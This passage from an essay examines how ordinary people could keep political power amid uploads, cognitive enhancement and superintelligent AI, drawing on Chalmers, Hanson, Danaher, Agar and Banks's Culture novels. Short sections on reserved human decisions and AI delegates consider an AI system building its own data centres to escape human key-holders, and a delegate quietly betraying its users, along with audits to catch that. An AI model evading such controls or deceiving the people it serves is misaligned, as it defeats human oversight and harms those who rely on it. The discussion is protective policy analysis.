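Her consciousness seems very unlikely to vanish suddenly at one of the replacements, because engineers could divide that step into smaller ones until the difference between full consciousness and none depended on a single neuron or a part of one. If it faded instead, she might see only in black and white halfway through, yet she would describe a red sunset as she always had and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that someone whose mind works normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He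 concludes that her consciousness most probably lasts through every replacement, including the last.

Some patients with Anton's syndrome are that wrong: they have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that these patients' brains do not work normally, whereas the woman's does. But hers works normally only in the sense that it produces the same behaviour and beliefs. If the replacements copy everything that leads her to say she sees red, she will say it whether or not she sees it, so her saying it is not evidence either way.

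The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *The Conscious Brain* (2012) that consciousness depends on particular processes in neurons as well as on the functions they perform. If so, the replacements could preserve everything she does and still take away her experience. Prinz's *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013) also challenges Chalmers's argument that machine intelligence will explode, which is one of the main reasons to consider uploading. He objects that by the same reasoning, the explosion would already have happened. This objection is less reassuring than it was in 2013, because AI has since improved very quickly, whether or not Chalmers's argument was sound.

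Pigliucci, who disputes Chalmers's claims in *Mind uploading* (2014), has compared consciousness to photosynthesis, which a computer can model in every detail without making any sugar. Chalmers accepts that some things do not survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm, for example, isn't wet. But a simulated computer is still a computer, because being one depends only on organisation. Chalmers thinks consciousness is more like computing than like rain because of the replacement argument.

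The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested a test in which surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness with a real chip, and the patient says whether anything is missing. A report of a loss would be informative, but a report that all was well would settle little if the chip copied the old tissue perfectly, because the patient would then say the same thing whether or not the chip supported consciousness.

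Chalmers predicts that most people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right, even if his argument for their consciousness is wrong. A society could therefore give votes to uploads that aren't conscious, or refuse them to uploads that are, and never discover its mistake.

### Would it be the same person?

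An upload might be conscious and still not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without harm. The original, BioDave, goes home, while the upload, DigiDave, wakes up in a computer. Most people would say BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and his friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn DigiDave into Dave.

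Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. If surgeons replaced one per cent of Dave's brain each month, he wouldn't seem to become someone else in any one month, so after 100 months he would still seem to be Dave. The surgeons could do the same thing in hours or seconds. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once, which is much the same as scanning it, destroying it and starting the copy.

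Chalmers concedes that these arguments cannot both be right. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. Other philosophers are also divided. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

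Unfortunately, laboratories are working towards the destructive kind of uploading, in which slicing the brain destroys it. Nobody has a way to replace neurons one by one in a living person.

Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI to survive may end their own lives. Many enthusiasts think a person is a pattern of information, so they believe she could move to a computer. Schneider objects that a computer could run the same pattern in ten places, and one person cannot be ten people. And if a person is her pattern, a big enough change to her memory and way of thinking could end her even if she never left her own brain. Anyone who thinks a person is her living brain has an even simpler reason to refuse uploading, because the brain would not move to the computer.

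Chalmers thinks that a person could survive a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened gradually and each stage followed naturally from the one before. Growing up is a bit like this. An adult has very little in common with the baby she was, but few people think that the baby died. Still, growing up takes 20 years and follows a course that billions of people have taken. Someone trying to keep pace with AI would have to change much faster, and nobody knows how fast a person could change and still survive.

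Small errors could have the same effect as deliberate changes. According to the 2026 memo, most existing models leave out the rules by which a brain changes as it learns. An upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years on a strong drug, with different moods and a different way of learning. It could pass every test on its first day and become a different person a few months later.

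### A thousand copies and one election

Even if everyone agreed that uploads were people, it would be hard to decide how many votes they should have. Elections work partly because voters cannot copy themselves. Suppose an upload moves to a town with 10,000 other voters and runs extra copies of herself on election day. The copies start with the same opinions, so they vote together. If everyone else voted at random, as the Banzhaf index assumes, the gap between the two sides would be under 200 votes about 95 per cent of the time. Two hundred copies could therefore decide almost any such election. Real voters are less evenly divided, so she might need a thousand copies.

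If every copy had a vote, money could buy elections directly. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 of the chips used for AI, costing around $40,000 an hour. Running a thousand copies for the hour it takes to vote would cost $40 million, which is too much for a town but not for a large country. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, running those thousand copies would cost $40,000.

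A waiting period would make this much more expensive. If a copy had to run for five years before it could vote, each vote would cost about $1.75 billion at the memo's price, or $1.75 million after the same thousandfold fall. But the copies could work during those five years, and if they earned enough to cover their running costs, the votes would cost nothing.

Giving each original person one vote to share among all her copies would remove the incentive to make copies for elections. This would be fair while the copies agreed, but after ten years one might be a nurse and another might own a mine, and they could disagree about nearly everything. If there were a thousand copies, each would have a thousandth of a vote on the laws that governed her life, including laws on whether her employer could delete her. The arguments from self-government and legitimacy would apply to her as much as to anyone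 else. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether BioDave or DigiDave cast Dave's vote. Uploads who never died would keep their votes forever.

A third possibility is to limit copying, perhaps to one running version of each person and a stored backup. Everyone could then have a full vote, and the electorate would keep the variety that Madison relied on. To enforce this limit, inspectors would have to look inside every large data centre, which would give them a great deal of power over the uploads who lived there. Countries that allowed unlimited copying might also get richer, and others would be tempted to follow.

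A limit still seems the best of the three rules while an upload needs thousands of chips, because a population of copies would be hard to hide. As hardware improved, copies would become easier to hide and the limit harder to enforce. Any of the three rules would also need a registrar who could tell uploads from imitations. Otherwise a company could train a language model on a dead woman's diary and claim her vote. The imitation might pass an interview, so the registrar would have to examine how it worked inside.

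### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world with very little restraint on copying. He assumes that uploads, which he calls ems, arrive before any other kind of AI that can do most human jobs, and then applies ordinary economics. Employers copy the best workers as often as they like, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a biological brain. Many exist for only a few hours to do one task, then end or retire to a slower speed.

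Biological people could not compete with workers who cost less than food, so they would all have to retire. Hanson thinks they could live very well if they owned shares or property beforehand, because he expects the em economy to double every month or so. An investment that doubled monthly would turn $1,000 into about $4 million in a year. People who owned nothing beforehand would need charity or some kind of insurance. Biological people as a whole would own a shrinking share of the economy and have little to do with running it. An em running at the typical speed would experience 38 years during a biological person's two-week holiday.

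Hanson again relies on shared law to protect the property of the retired, who would have little other protection. Voting would not solve the problem neatly either. If all copies of one original shared a vote, the entire em population would have fewer than a thousand votes, and billions of retired people could tax it as they pleased. If each copy had a vote, the ems could outvote the retired. Under either rule, the losing side would have a strong reason to ignore the result.

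As of late 2026, uploads seem unlikely to arrive before AI that can do most human jobs. According to the 2026 memo, the chips needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. On current hardware, emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed and cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the same expert in the flesh, the memo estimates. These estimates are rough and were made with help from an AI model. But even if they are ten times too pessimistic, uploads would be a very expensive way to get work done. Uploads would probably not put biological people out of work, because AI systems would put uploads out of work too.

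Hanson's book is still useful as a picture of what competition does to minds that anyone can copy. Employers would keep copying the people who worked hardest and minded deletion least. After enough rounds, the population might still remember human childhoods but have very few of the habits most people now value.

### Who would have kept power?

Uploads would also depend on whoever ran their computers. A biological person can close her account with a technology company, but an upload living on the company's machines could not leave so easily. The company could pause her, copy her without asking, or edit her until she agreed with it. Madison did not trust judges to be independent if the legislature controlled their salaries, and a company would have far more control over an upload than that. Uploads could be an independent party in a balance of power only if they owned their hardware or had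 an enforced right to move between rival hosts.

Suppose they managed this, and eventually ran the world. If Chalmers is right about gradual replacement, the people who uploaded that way would still be alive and in power. If Schneider is right, many of them would have died and left their power to successors with the same memories. That would have satisfied Moravec, but it is not what they uploaded for. If biological theorists are right, the rulers would have no experiences at all, so nobody would be in charge, even though the society had meant to keep people in power.

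These questions matter much less to people who had not uploaded, because others would rule them whatever the answers. A woman who kept her biological brain would need some power of her own, such as a vote for a separate chamber that could veto laws on food, land and air. Uploads could not dilute her vote by copying themselves if only biological people elected that chamber. But the chamber would have to work at her speed, and a week's debate would feel like 19 years to an upload running a thousand times faster.

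## Would enhanced people protect the interests of everyone else?

A chamber elected by biological people could veto a law on food or land, but its members would first have to understand what the law would do. If AI systems had drafted it from more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, the members might have to vote without that understanding. Enhanced people could perhaps follow the reasoning and explain it. Everyone else would then depend on enhanced people and would want to know whether to trust them.

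### Decisions that only a few can follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher thinks governments can lose their right to rule if people can't understand their decisions. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) is about governments that rely on algorithms to gather data, process it and recommend what to do. An ordinary example is a tax office that lets software choose whom to audit.

Danaher argues that because governments use force to carry out their decisions, people must be able to take part in those decisions and understand how they are made. Relying on algorithms makes both harder, which threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good and nobody misuses the data.

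Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on any free shelf, so a kettle may end up next to a novel. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions will become similarly hard to follow. Telling a taxpayer that software picks out likely tax evaders would not be enough. He must be able to examine and dispute the factors that led the software to pick him, though he need not understand every line of code.

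Danaher does not want to ban such systems, because they may catch more evaders than officials can, and careful design may make them less biased. He also thinks making them all simple would be very hard. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm runs on top of many others. He considers several ways to keep people involved instead.

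One option Danaher considers is a legal right to have a person review an automated decision. European law already contained such a right when he wrote, and the General Data Protection Regulation has had a similar one since 2018. Danaher doubts this is enough. If nobody can understand the system, the reviewer can't either, and if only a few experts can, citizens and judges will have to take their word for it. That amounts to rule by those who know best, which Estlund rejected.

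Brin's older idea is that citizens should use cameras and sensors to watch the people who watch them. This might expose a dishonest official, but a recording would not show why an algorithm chose one taxpayer over another.

Enhancement might help people understand AI systems directly. Danaher distinguishes modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly beyond the best existing human abilities, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. He thinks modest enhancement would fail by itself, because even the ablest people can't follow a system that combines billions of pieces of data. But it might work together with human review if the law allowed only systems that the ablest people could follow, and enhancement brought everyone else up to their level. He considers this the most promising combination but is not optimistic. The technology may not arrive in time, the rich may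 keep it for themselves, and people would still have to learn how the systems worked.

The required gain could be very large. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 145 could follow the permitted AI systems. Even if everyone gained 7 points, roughly what selecting among ten embryos might offer, fewer than one person in a hundred could follow them. For half the population to do so, everyone would have to gain 45 points. IQ is only a rough guide, because training and spare time matter too. Still, insisting on simpler systems would surely be easier than raising everyone's intelligence that much.

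By Danaher's standard, legitimacy is not restored if only a few people can follow the decisions. But everyone else can still get some of the benefits of understanding from those who do understand. Few patients can read a brain scan, for example, but they can ask a second doctor, who has no reason to defend the first one's mistakes. Enhanced experts could protect the public in a similar way if they came from rival groups, published their reasons and could lose their posts. Government by AI would then be about as legitimate as a modern tax code, which hardly anyone understands. It would be less legitimate than that if all the experts worked for the company that built the system.

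*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. It also argues that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. But the officials who put an algorithm in charge do have them. A minister who can't explain why a woman lost her disability benefit has failed her, even if an algorithm did the calculation.

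### May the more intelligent take charge?

In a 2009 chapter, the bioethicist Daniel Wikler considered whether enhanced people could rightly restrict other people's freedom. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the chapter at length. Wikler starts with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. Some of them manage well on a farm but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Humane governments then take away some of these people's rights to protect them.

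An enhanced majority might similarly build a world in which people of ordinary ability could no longer manage. Renting a flat, for example, might mean negotiating a 400-page contract that changed every hour. Wikler concluded that the enhanced would then be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons.

Hanson asks people who think their superior minds entitle them to run others' lives whether they would let future people with much better minds run theirs. Anyone who says no has to explain why the people they want to protect can't also say no.

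*Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies to Wikler on behalf of people of ordinary ability. It argues that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict everyone else's. The argument holds if competence means being able to run one's own life to some fixed standard, but Wikler's farm example suggests that the standard rises as life becomes more complicated.

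But the enhanced majority would be responsible for making life so complicated, so it would owe everyone else simpler contracts and some help rather than guardians. Disability law has been moving in this direction. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise disabled people's equal legal capacity and to support them in using it. In 2023 Ireland began to replace the practice of making adults wards of court with several levels of support, although a court can still appoint someone to decide for a person who cannot.

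Enhanced people would also put themselves at risk by using Wikler's argument. If greater intelligence entitled them to take charge of everyone else, it would also entitle more intelligent AI systems to take charge of them. Enhanced people who wanted to keep their own power would therefore have good reason to defend the rights of less able people.

### Could some people count for more?

Wikler's guardians would at least act for the good of the people they controlled. A more extreme possibility is that enhanced people would matter more than other people, which philosophers call having a higher moral status, and would be right to put themselves first. Most people think that a sheep matters, for example, but less than a human being.

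In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status above that of a person. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) sets out his case and disputes it. Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold, which anyone crosses who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account. In his view, reasoning better does not raise a person's moral status further, just as a brilliant lawyer has no stronger right to life than a mediocre one. Buchanan also points out that nobody has managed to describe what a higher threshold would be.

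Agar answers that a scale can have more than one threshold. A school that teaches Spanish may put students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Small differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but a big enough improvement moves a student up. Similarly, all existing people might be in the same moral class even if there is a higher one. Agar is not surprised that nobody can describe a higher class. If it depended on a kind of reasoning that people can't do, they wouldn't understand it well enough to describe it, because really understanding a piece of reasoning involves being able to do it. Someone who really understands a mathematical proof, for example, can reproduce its main steps.

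As evidence for a higher level of status, he points out that we already recognize three levels, those of rocks, sentient animals and people. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so he thinks there is probably at least one more level in the vast range above human ability.

Agar argues that ordinary people would be worse off even if beings with this higher status, whom he calls post-persons, always treated them exactly as they deserved. It may be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to save a town, and post-persons might rightly choose ordinary people for such sacrifices. Such emergencies are rare, but post-persons would often have opportunities to benefit from sacrificing people. For example, people perform painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If that is acceptable, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on people, who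 would be ideal subjects because they are closely related to post-persons.

Agar also doesn't expect ordinary people to get much in return. Monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it before a human patient. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, and that nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would come before everyone else's.

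Three levels are weak evidence for a fourth, and Agar admits that his argument has the usual weaknesses of reasoning from a few cases. His conclusion about experiments also assumes that people are justified in experimenting on monkeys. Someone who thinks those experiments are wrong has no reason to accept that post-persons may experiment on people.

It is also unclear how anyone would know that post-persons had arrived. Agar thinks people should defer to enhanced beings on questions of moral status if those beings are sincere. But enhanced beings would be judging their own case, and they could be sincere and still wrong, as many slave owners were when they believed they were superior. A judge may not hear a case about her own property, however honest and clever she is. A constitution could apply the same principle by giving everyone equal status, whether or not philosophers agreed that everyone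 deserved it.

Equal status would protect enhanced people too. *Weak transhumanism* cites an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement might lower a person's moral status instead of raising it. An unenhanced majority that feared cyborgs might want to believe this.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas takes a middle position. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas, 2013), he argues that Buchanan's reply to the worry about higher status fails but that another reply is available. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015), he concludes that the harms of enhancement are a stronger reason against it than Buchanan had allowed, though not obviously a decisive one, so the benefits still have to be weighed.

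### Enhancement for everyone

One way to prevent an enhanced elite is to make enhancement available to all. Critics of genetic enhancement tend to assume that its collective harms would outweigh the benefits to individuals, and defenders tend to assume the opposite. In *Enhancement and Equality*, Bognar (2012) tries to work out when individual benefits and collective harms conflict. Much depends on whether people benefit from a trait only by having more of it than others. If everyone grew ten centimetres taller, nobody would get a better view at a concert, but if nearly everyone became immune to a disease, even those without immunity would be safer.

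Greater intelligence could benefit everyone, for example if a cleverer population discovered more medicines. But in an argument over who gets the last hospital bed, intelligence helps a person only if they are cleverer than their opponent. Wide access to enhancement would therefore do little to change who wins arguments among people, although it might help people as a whole in arguments with AI systems.

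Making enhancement widely available would be hard. *'Beyond' Human Enhancement* criticizes the enhancement debate for largely ignoring developing countries. More than two billion people had no internet access in 2025, and connecting a village is much cheaper than giving everyone in it an implant or IVF.

Wide access could also make life worse for people who refuse enhancement. Shops, forms and courts will still have to suit unenhanced people if only one person in a hundred is enhanced, but if 95 are, the other five will be in the position of Wikler's farm workers who move to the city. So a policy of enhancement for all needs a guarantee that people can get by without it, such as the right to deal with a public office in ordinary language and at ordinary speed.

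### Making people kinder

Enhanced people's greater intelligence would not help everyone else if they were selfish. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) argues that people should also look for biological ways to improve their morals. Persson and Savulescu point out that humanity can already wipe out life on Earth, and they think moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. Making people cleverer adds to the danger because it is easier to do harm than good. A house takes months to build but only an afternoon to burn down, so increasing everyone's abilities helps the few who want to do harm more than it helps those who want to do good.

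Persson and Savulescu were answering the philosopher John Harris, who had objected that moral enhancement would interfere with freedom, could not target immoral dispositions precisely, and was unnecessary because better reasoning would be enough. The objection about freedom is weaker than it sounds, because some people are naturally so sympathetic that they could hardly bring themselves to hurt anyone, and we don't think of them as unfree. The objection would be much stronger if a government forced people to undergo the treatment.

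The objection about precision has held up well. In 2005 researchers reported that the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money, but a large replication in 2020 found no overall effect. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin could lead people to favour their own group. A drug that made enhanced people more loyal to one another would be worse for everyone else than no drug at all.

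Even a treatment that worked would have to reach the people with the most power, who would be the most important to treat and the hardest to compel. If they controlled the treatment, they might prefer to make everyone else more trusting.

### The charge of eugenics

Critics have accused supporters of enhancement of reviving eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a version of this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want enhanced researchers to solve AI alignment. The essay argues that they oppose superintelligence only for now and hope it will eventually help "posthumans" replace our species. It calls this goal "digital eugenics" and says it is more extreme than the old kind because it would replace people instead of improving them.

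The evidence comes mainly from Yudkowsky's interviews. He has said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he added that people do not face this choice. He has also asked whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once parents could have enhanced ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. But in the same conversation, he saw a case for letting people already alive refuse any brain upgrade.

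Defenders of enhancement usually argue that coercion made eugenics so terrible. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many without their consent, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Parents who choose an embryo do not stop anyone else from having children. In his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*, Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, defended parents' freedom to make more modest choices.

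This is a good answer about methods, but it does not address the attitude behind the choice. Many disabled people hear a judgement about their own lives when others describe children like them as a mistake to avoid. A choice that is legally free can still be hard to refuse if schools and employers come to expect it. The danger would be greatest if political rights depended on enhancement. A state that gave extra votes to people with implants would be treating everyone else as inferior stock, even if it sterilised nobody.

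The charge does not refute the case for halting AI development. The Truthdig essay itself calls for a permanent ban, citing doubts that anyone could ever control a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky's remarks do matter when deciding whom to trust, because someone who regards ordinary children as a misfortune is unlikely to be a good defender of the people who have them.

### A representative with an implant

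Suppose voters elect a woman because her brain implant connects her to an AI system that helps her follow the national budget. She may be honest and still be a weak representative. If she needs a company's engineers to keep the implant working, she will hesitate before voting to break up that company. Even if the company never threatens her, she will know what a delayed repair would do to her.

Someone might also break into the device. Researchers have been developing an artificial hippocampus, a device to help people with Alzheimer's disease form memories. In *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (Michałowska, 2022), Woodrow Barfield, who writes about law and cyborgs, thinks that a later version might alter the memories of healthy people, and that an intruder with access to it would threaten their freedom of thought.

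Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can change a politician's memories, but other medical devices have had security flaws. In 2017 American regulators announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. Brain signals can also reveal private information. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures of numbers, banks and faces to volunteers wearing cheap headsets. Because the brain responds differently to things that matter to a person, the recordings reduced the uncertainty about private facts, such as which bank a volunteer used, by roughly 15 to 40 per cent. A foreign government would be interested in similar clues about what a minister recognised during a negotiation.

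A maker can also go out of business or lose interest. Second Sight, an American company, gave more than 350 people a form of artificial vision by implanting electrodes in their eyes. It stopped supporting the device around 2020, and some users lost their sight again when parts failed. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. When its maker ran out of money, surgeons removed it, although she wanted to keep it and had come to see it as part of herself. A representative who had used an implant to help her think for ten years might be less able without it than she was before she got it.

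Some of these risks have familiar remedies. Regulators could make companies set aside money for long-term support and leave copies of their software with an independent body. Users could switch off the wireless connection, as doctors did with US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart device in 2007. Even so, a screen is much easier to replace than an implant, and it is nearly as fast for the long decisions a representative makes.

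### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and to information derived from it. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the amendment to the American company Emotiv, which had stored data from a headset worn by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

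In the United States, the protection of neural data depends on the state. Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana's law took effect in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. Connecticut protects measurements of the brain and spinal cord, while Colorado and California also include the nerves in the rest of the body. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person.

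In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. It is not binding, so each country decides whether and how to apply it.

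Most of these rules are about privacy. They might stop a company from selling a representative's neural data, but they would not generally make it repair her implant or keep it from changing the AI system she thinks with. Courts will also have to decide how older rights apply. Barfield asks, for example, what would happen to the right against self-incrimination if investigators could get evidence directly from a suspect's mind.

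Jaynes (2020), in *Citizenship as the exception to the rule*, points out that the law has no test for when a person with technology in her body counts as a cyborg rather than an ordinary human. He worries that heavily augmented people might lose human rights protections if lawmakers refused to give legal standing to the AI systems inside them. The simplest solution is to avoid the distinction by letting a person keep all her rights, and gain no new ones, however much technology she installs.

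### Owning the machines

Unenhanced people would depend less on enhanced representatives if they had protections of their own, such as a share in the companies and machines that produce most of the wealth. Dividends could replace wages if wages disappeared, and shareholders could vote to dismiss managers who treated the public badly.

Handing out shares once is not enough to keep ownership broad. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little because they needed cash, and insiders ended up controlling the most valuable companies. A public fund avoids this by holding the shares for everyone and paying out part of the income. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982.

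Alaska's experience also shows how a stronger party can reduce the payment. The 2016 dividend should have been about $2,000, but the governor vetoed half the money to help close a budget deficit. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017 and ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend every year. Alaskans' remedy depends on elections rather than ownership. They can punish politicians who cut the dividend, and they have often elected people who promised to restore it.

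A company could also reduce its owners' voting power without taking any of their shares. If the public holds 200 of a company's 1,000 shares, it has a fifth of the votes. That falls to a tenth if the company issues another 1,000 shares to a business that its AI managers control. Laws already limit this sort of dilution, and a country could go further by forbidding AI systems to own shares or sit on boards.

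Once people were the weaker party, they would depend on courts and share registers to protect their shares from those who controlled the machines. They could not enforce their rights alone, so they would need allies who relied on the same property law, such as smaller companies, foreign investors or, if Robin Hanson is right, AI systems with property of their own. The more allies who would lose if that law were broken, the safer people's shares would be. A public fund that was the only shareholder would have no such allies, so it might be better for people to own large minority stakes in many companies than all of one.

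### Decisions that only people may make

A constitution could also allow only people to make certain decisions, such as whether to go to war, change the constitution or let an AI system modify itself. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check that either side complied.

Danaher borrows three terms from the debate about military robots to describe how people take part in a decision. A person is "in the loop" if the machine can't act without her command, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but she can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts by itself and she can't override it. A reserved decision needs someone in the loop, because a fast system may finish before a person on the loop objects.

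Societies can't reserve many decisions for people. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 208 people working a full eight-hour day. With only twenty reviewers, each would have about a minute per decision and would soon approve nearly everything. Societies would do better to reserve a few decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, and give people weeks to think about them.

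A legal rule alone would not stop a much stronger party from ignoring the reserved list. A stronger safeguard is to build machinery that cannot work without human consent, as with nuclear weapons that will not arm without a code. Officials in several countries could each hold part of a key to the largest data centres, so that no single government could use or surrender it. People would then have power because others needed them. But an AI system that could build its own data centres would no longer need the key. To prevent this, the keyholders would have to notice the first such data centre and act while they still controlled the supplies for it, or other AI systems would have to refuse to help build it.

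### AI delegates

The remaining possibility is to give each person an AI delegate that works only for her. It could read the budget, explain who would lose from it, negotiate her rent and tell her representative what she wanted. If it worked, she could keep up with events without changing her brain or trusting people who had changed theirs.

Danaher considered a similar idea and was sceptical. Companies and governments have far more data than individuals, so their systems will usually be better informed. Most people can't build their own delegates and would have to rely on those who can. The partnership also might not increase their understanding, because, as in chess, it might work best when people stopped second-guessing the machine.

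An AI delegate could be useful even to someone who did not understand its work, as a good lawyer is. But lawyers have a duty to their clients, and a firm generally may not act for both sides in a dispute. An AI company might supply the same model to a tenant and her landlord, or to the tax office and everyone it investigates. If the model slightly favours the company's largest customers, no individual user is likely to notice.

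Suppose a delegate betrays its user in one case out of every hundred. If she picks 20 cases at random and has a rival system check them, she has only an 18 per cent chance of finding a betrayal:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If fifteen users each check 20 cases and pool their results, they cover 300 cases, and the chance of finding a betrayal rises to about 95 per cent. A union of a million users could find even very rare betrayals. This assumes that the checker can recognise a betrayal and is not colluding with the delegate, so the union would need checkers from several competing suppliers.

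Detecting a betrayal helps users only if they can act on it. They would need the right to move their records and instructions to another supplier, and preferably the ability to run a delegate on their own computer. Courts could fine a supplier that still depended on customers or the state, but one that needed neither could ignore the fine. Its users would then have to rely on rival suppliers still wanting their business.

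## How has fiction imagined people among machine minds?

Shares, reserved decisions and AI delegates each protect people in one part of life. A novelist who writes about superintelligent machines has to imagine the whole society, including who does the work, what happens to murderers and why the machines haven't taken everything. In some novels, people are safe because the machines are kind. In others, people have banned the machines or changed themselves to keep up, and in a few, nothing protects ordinary people.

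### Machines that are kind

Kind AIs called Minds run the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society, but its people also vote. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains that anyone can propose a ballot on any issue and that every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. A machine usually carries out the decision, though, and Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed and "very short". Each starship is run by a Mind without help from the people on board, whose status he describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". They can ask for a detour, for example to watch a supernova, and even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to listen.

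In the Culture novels, the Minds treat people very well and give them a formal say, but it is much less clear that people can stop the Minds from doing anything. Wikipedia's article *The Culture* notes that characters wonder whether the Minds secretly steer the votes, and that biological people seldom take part in high-level decisions.

One exception is the vote on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire. Ships and habitats voted separately, and those that opposed the war declared themselves neutral. Many never rejoined. Banks thought living in space would make it easier to leave, because a state can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a self-sufficient ship can go elsewhere. This argument is good for ships but not for their passengers, since a woman who disagreed with her ship's Mind could move to another ship, but a Mind would run that one too.

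Banks gave only a brief account of why the Minds are kind. In it, AIs design new AIs to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy existence, but he doesn't list caring about people. He thought AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that none would want to fill the universe with copies of itself because that would be boring. An AI system with a different goal might never get bored. The Culture is about nine thousand years old, so its AIs have had many chances to pass on the wrong values. A few do turn out badly and have to accept a redesign, a smaller role or exile, but this works only while most of the powerful Minds remain decent.

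Banks did not offer the Culture as a forecast. In 2010 email interviews that Roberts (2014) published in the magazine Strange Horizons, he said he hoped people might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". But he thought humans were too xenophobic and selfish to build a utopia without changing their genes, and said he would bet on the cynics. The blog post *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025) says the Culture's technology is advanced enough to make most problems obsolete.

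*Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, also gives a few humans some power because the Minds need them. Fal 'Ngeestra can guess what is happening from very little information and is nearly always right, so the Minds value her opinion on the war. Banks does not explain how she does it. In chess, human judgement stopped adding anything once the programs were good enough, and Fal's gift would probably become redundant too. Even if it stayed useful, it would not protect the trillions of people who lack it, and the Minds could still ignore her advice.

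### Is a kind machine enough?

Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans although he does not share their religion. He complains that people in the Culture have surrendered to machines. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) argues that his real complaint is that life there has no deeper meaning. In Heath's account, cultures used to compete partly by helping their members produce food, defend themselves and cooperate. Once machines do all that, the most attractive culture spreads. If Heath is right, people may give up power voluntarily because life is more fun without it.

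In *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat a witch, but he could have managed without them. Yudkowsky thinks people in the Culture have the same problem, because they need to be needed and the Minds don't need them. Banks partly agreed. He told Roberts that the wish not to feel useless was the one need the Culture could not meet from within, which is why it helps other civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that a Mind could do this work better and faster too.

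He would prefer people to grow into Minds gradually, with no greater minds around them in the meantime. One reader objected that among six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else. Another argued that people need the Minds to protect them from humans who want to seize power. Both objections raise the question of who would limit how fast people grow. If a superintelligent machine did, people would again depend on its goodwill.

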